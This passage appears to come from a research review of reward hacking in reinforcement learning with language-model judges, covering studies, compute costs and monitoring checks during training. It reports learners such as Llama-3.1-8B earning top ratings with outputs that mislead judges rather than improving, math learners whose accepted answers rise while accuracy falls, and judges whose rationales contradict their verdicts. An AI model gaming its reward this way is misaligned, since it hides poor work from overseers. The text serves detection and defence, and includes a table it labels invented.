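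Learners trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned nearly the maximum reward, but gpt-oss-120b's ratings of them rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the ratings kept rising. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training would not have predicted this difference, since a 14B judge without reasoning agreed with it slightly more than a 4B judge with reasoning did.

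The researchers then read the outputs and found that one of the learners, Llama-3.1-8B, had earned its high ratings with outputs that misled the judge rather than with better answers. It did this consistently across more than 100 examples. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions to guard against this did not stop it.

The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a baseline model's answers about 90% of the time, which placed this small learner above Gemini 2.5. Newer judges may be harder to mislead, but a larger or newer learner may also find better ways to mislead them.

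The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces. Judges that reasoned but had not learned from those traces produced learners whose ratings from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. So imitating the larger model's reasoning may have given the small judges its weaknesses too, so that a learner that fooled a small judge could also fool gpt-oss-120b.

Reasoning judges require a lot of computation in training. Liu and colleagues gave the judge 32 A100 processors, as many as they used to train the learner, and a full run took about 120 hours, or about 3,840 processor-hours for judging alone. At high effort, the judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, compared with 43 at low effort, but learners exploited the low-effort judges more. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one by one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also notes that sampling many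 long critiques from judges takes up a large share of the computation in each training step.

On tasks with known answers, researchers can measure the damage without relying on another judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small learners on school mathematics problems against judges that did not see the correct answers. For a learner with 1.5 billion parameters, the results on new problems were:

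| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted, start to end | Accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 78% to 99% | 61% to 43% |
| 7B judge | 66% to 78% | 61% to 61% |
| Correct answers | no judge | 61% to 65% |

The learner could therefore improve on this task, but it did not improve when trained with either judge. Training with the stronger judge at least did no measurable harm. Most of the wrong answers that judge accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, every step was right except the final sum.

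### Whether judges learn to please the meta-judge

Rewarding rationales gives the judge an incentive to write whatever the meta-judge scores highly, just as the learner has an incentive to write whatever the judge scores highly. A judge could choose the longer answer because of its length and then look for a reason likely to be in the key. This would earn the full reward whenever the longer answer was the better one.

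Wang and colleagues found that when they rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts fixed the contradiction, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons produced the verdict.

Some of the improvement is probably real, though. Verdicts became more accurate in all three studies, which better wording alone would not achieve. Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the meta-judge during training and Gemini-3-Pro to measure the results, and Wang and colleagues also used two different models, so the judges can't just have learned the quirks of a single meta-judge. They may still have learned preferences that many models share. The gain also carried over poorly to creative writing, where different people had written the key and rationale consistency rose by only 1.4 points.

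Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Judging the Justification*. They trained judges without reference reasons by checking whether each rationale's claims were supported, covered the important issues and justified the verdict. Then they changed an important fault or strength in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs. After training, their Llama judge updated its rationale to match the edit 89% of the time, up from 65%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true 11% of the time, down from 34%. A judge that had only learned to sound convincing would be unlikely to improve this much.

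Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the rationales report how the judge decides. They also retested the 8B judge that Lai and colleagues had trained to give good reasons. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the judge kept its choice on only 72% of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 68% for the untrained model. On the other 28%, the order or random variation must have determined the verdict, whatever reason the rationale gave.

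The combined reward looks better than rewarding verdicts alone, because it improved both verdicts and rationales. But once a judge has trained on a meta-judge's scores, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, those scores are no longer good evidence about its rationales. The operator then needs people to score the rationales, and cue tests to see what changes the verdicts.

### Checks to run during training

Tests from before the run can't show what the learner has discovered since, so the operator has to keep testing while it trains.

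1. Set aside some prompts that the learner never trains on. At regular intervals, have the current learner answer them.
2. Grade these answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps and watches whether the gap between the two grows. A judge that is always somewhat too lenient shifts its own curve by a constant, so it can't create a growing gap.
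3. Have people label a random sample of the new answers before they see any verdict. They should also read some of the highest-scoring ones, because the answers that best exploit the judge are likely to be among them.
4. Repeat the cue tests on the new answers. If the judge itself isn't changing, rerunning an old test on old answers will only give the old result. Look for features that have become more common during training, such as length or a certain format, then remove them from some answers and see whether the verdict changes.
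5. If the judge is also training, rerun the old cue tests too, and have people mark a sample of its rationales.

The invented results below show why the second judge can't replace people. Each percentage is the share of answers that passed, and people labelled 100 answers each time.

| Training step | Training judge | Second judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 55% | 54% |
| 200 | 74% | 66% | 64% |
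| 400 | 86% | 71% | 62% |
| 600 | 95% | 84% | 47% |

At step 400, the gap between the judges has grown from 5 points to 15, which is a warning. The human pass rate has fallen by only 2 points since step 200, well within the margin of error. At step 600, the gap has narrowed to 11 points because the second judge has started to accept the same bad answers as the first. An operator who watched only the judges might think the problem was going away. But the human pass rate is now 17 points lower than at step 200, with a standard error of 6.9 points, so the decline is probably real.

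In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a learner trained on its own verdicts raised its pass rate from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed at 20%. Adding more judges may not solve this problem. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors, even though it accepted an answer only if all three did.

When the human pass rate falls, the operator should restore a version of the learner from before the decline and fix the judge before resuming training. Otherwise the learner will probably exploit the same flaw again.
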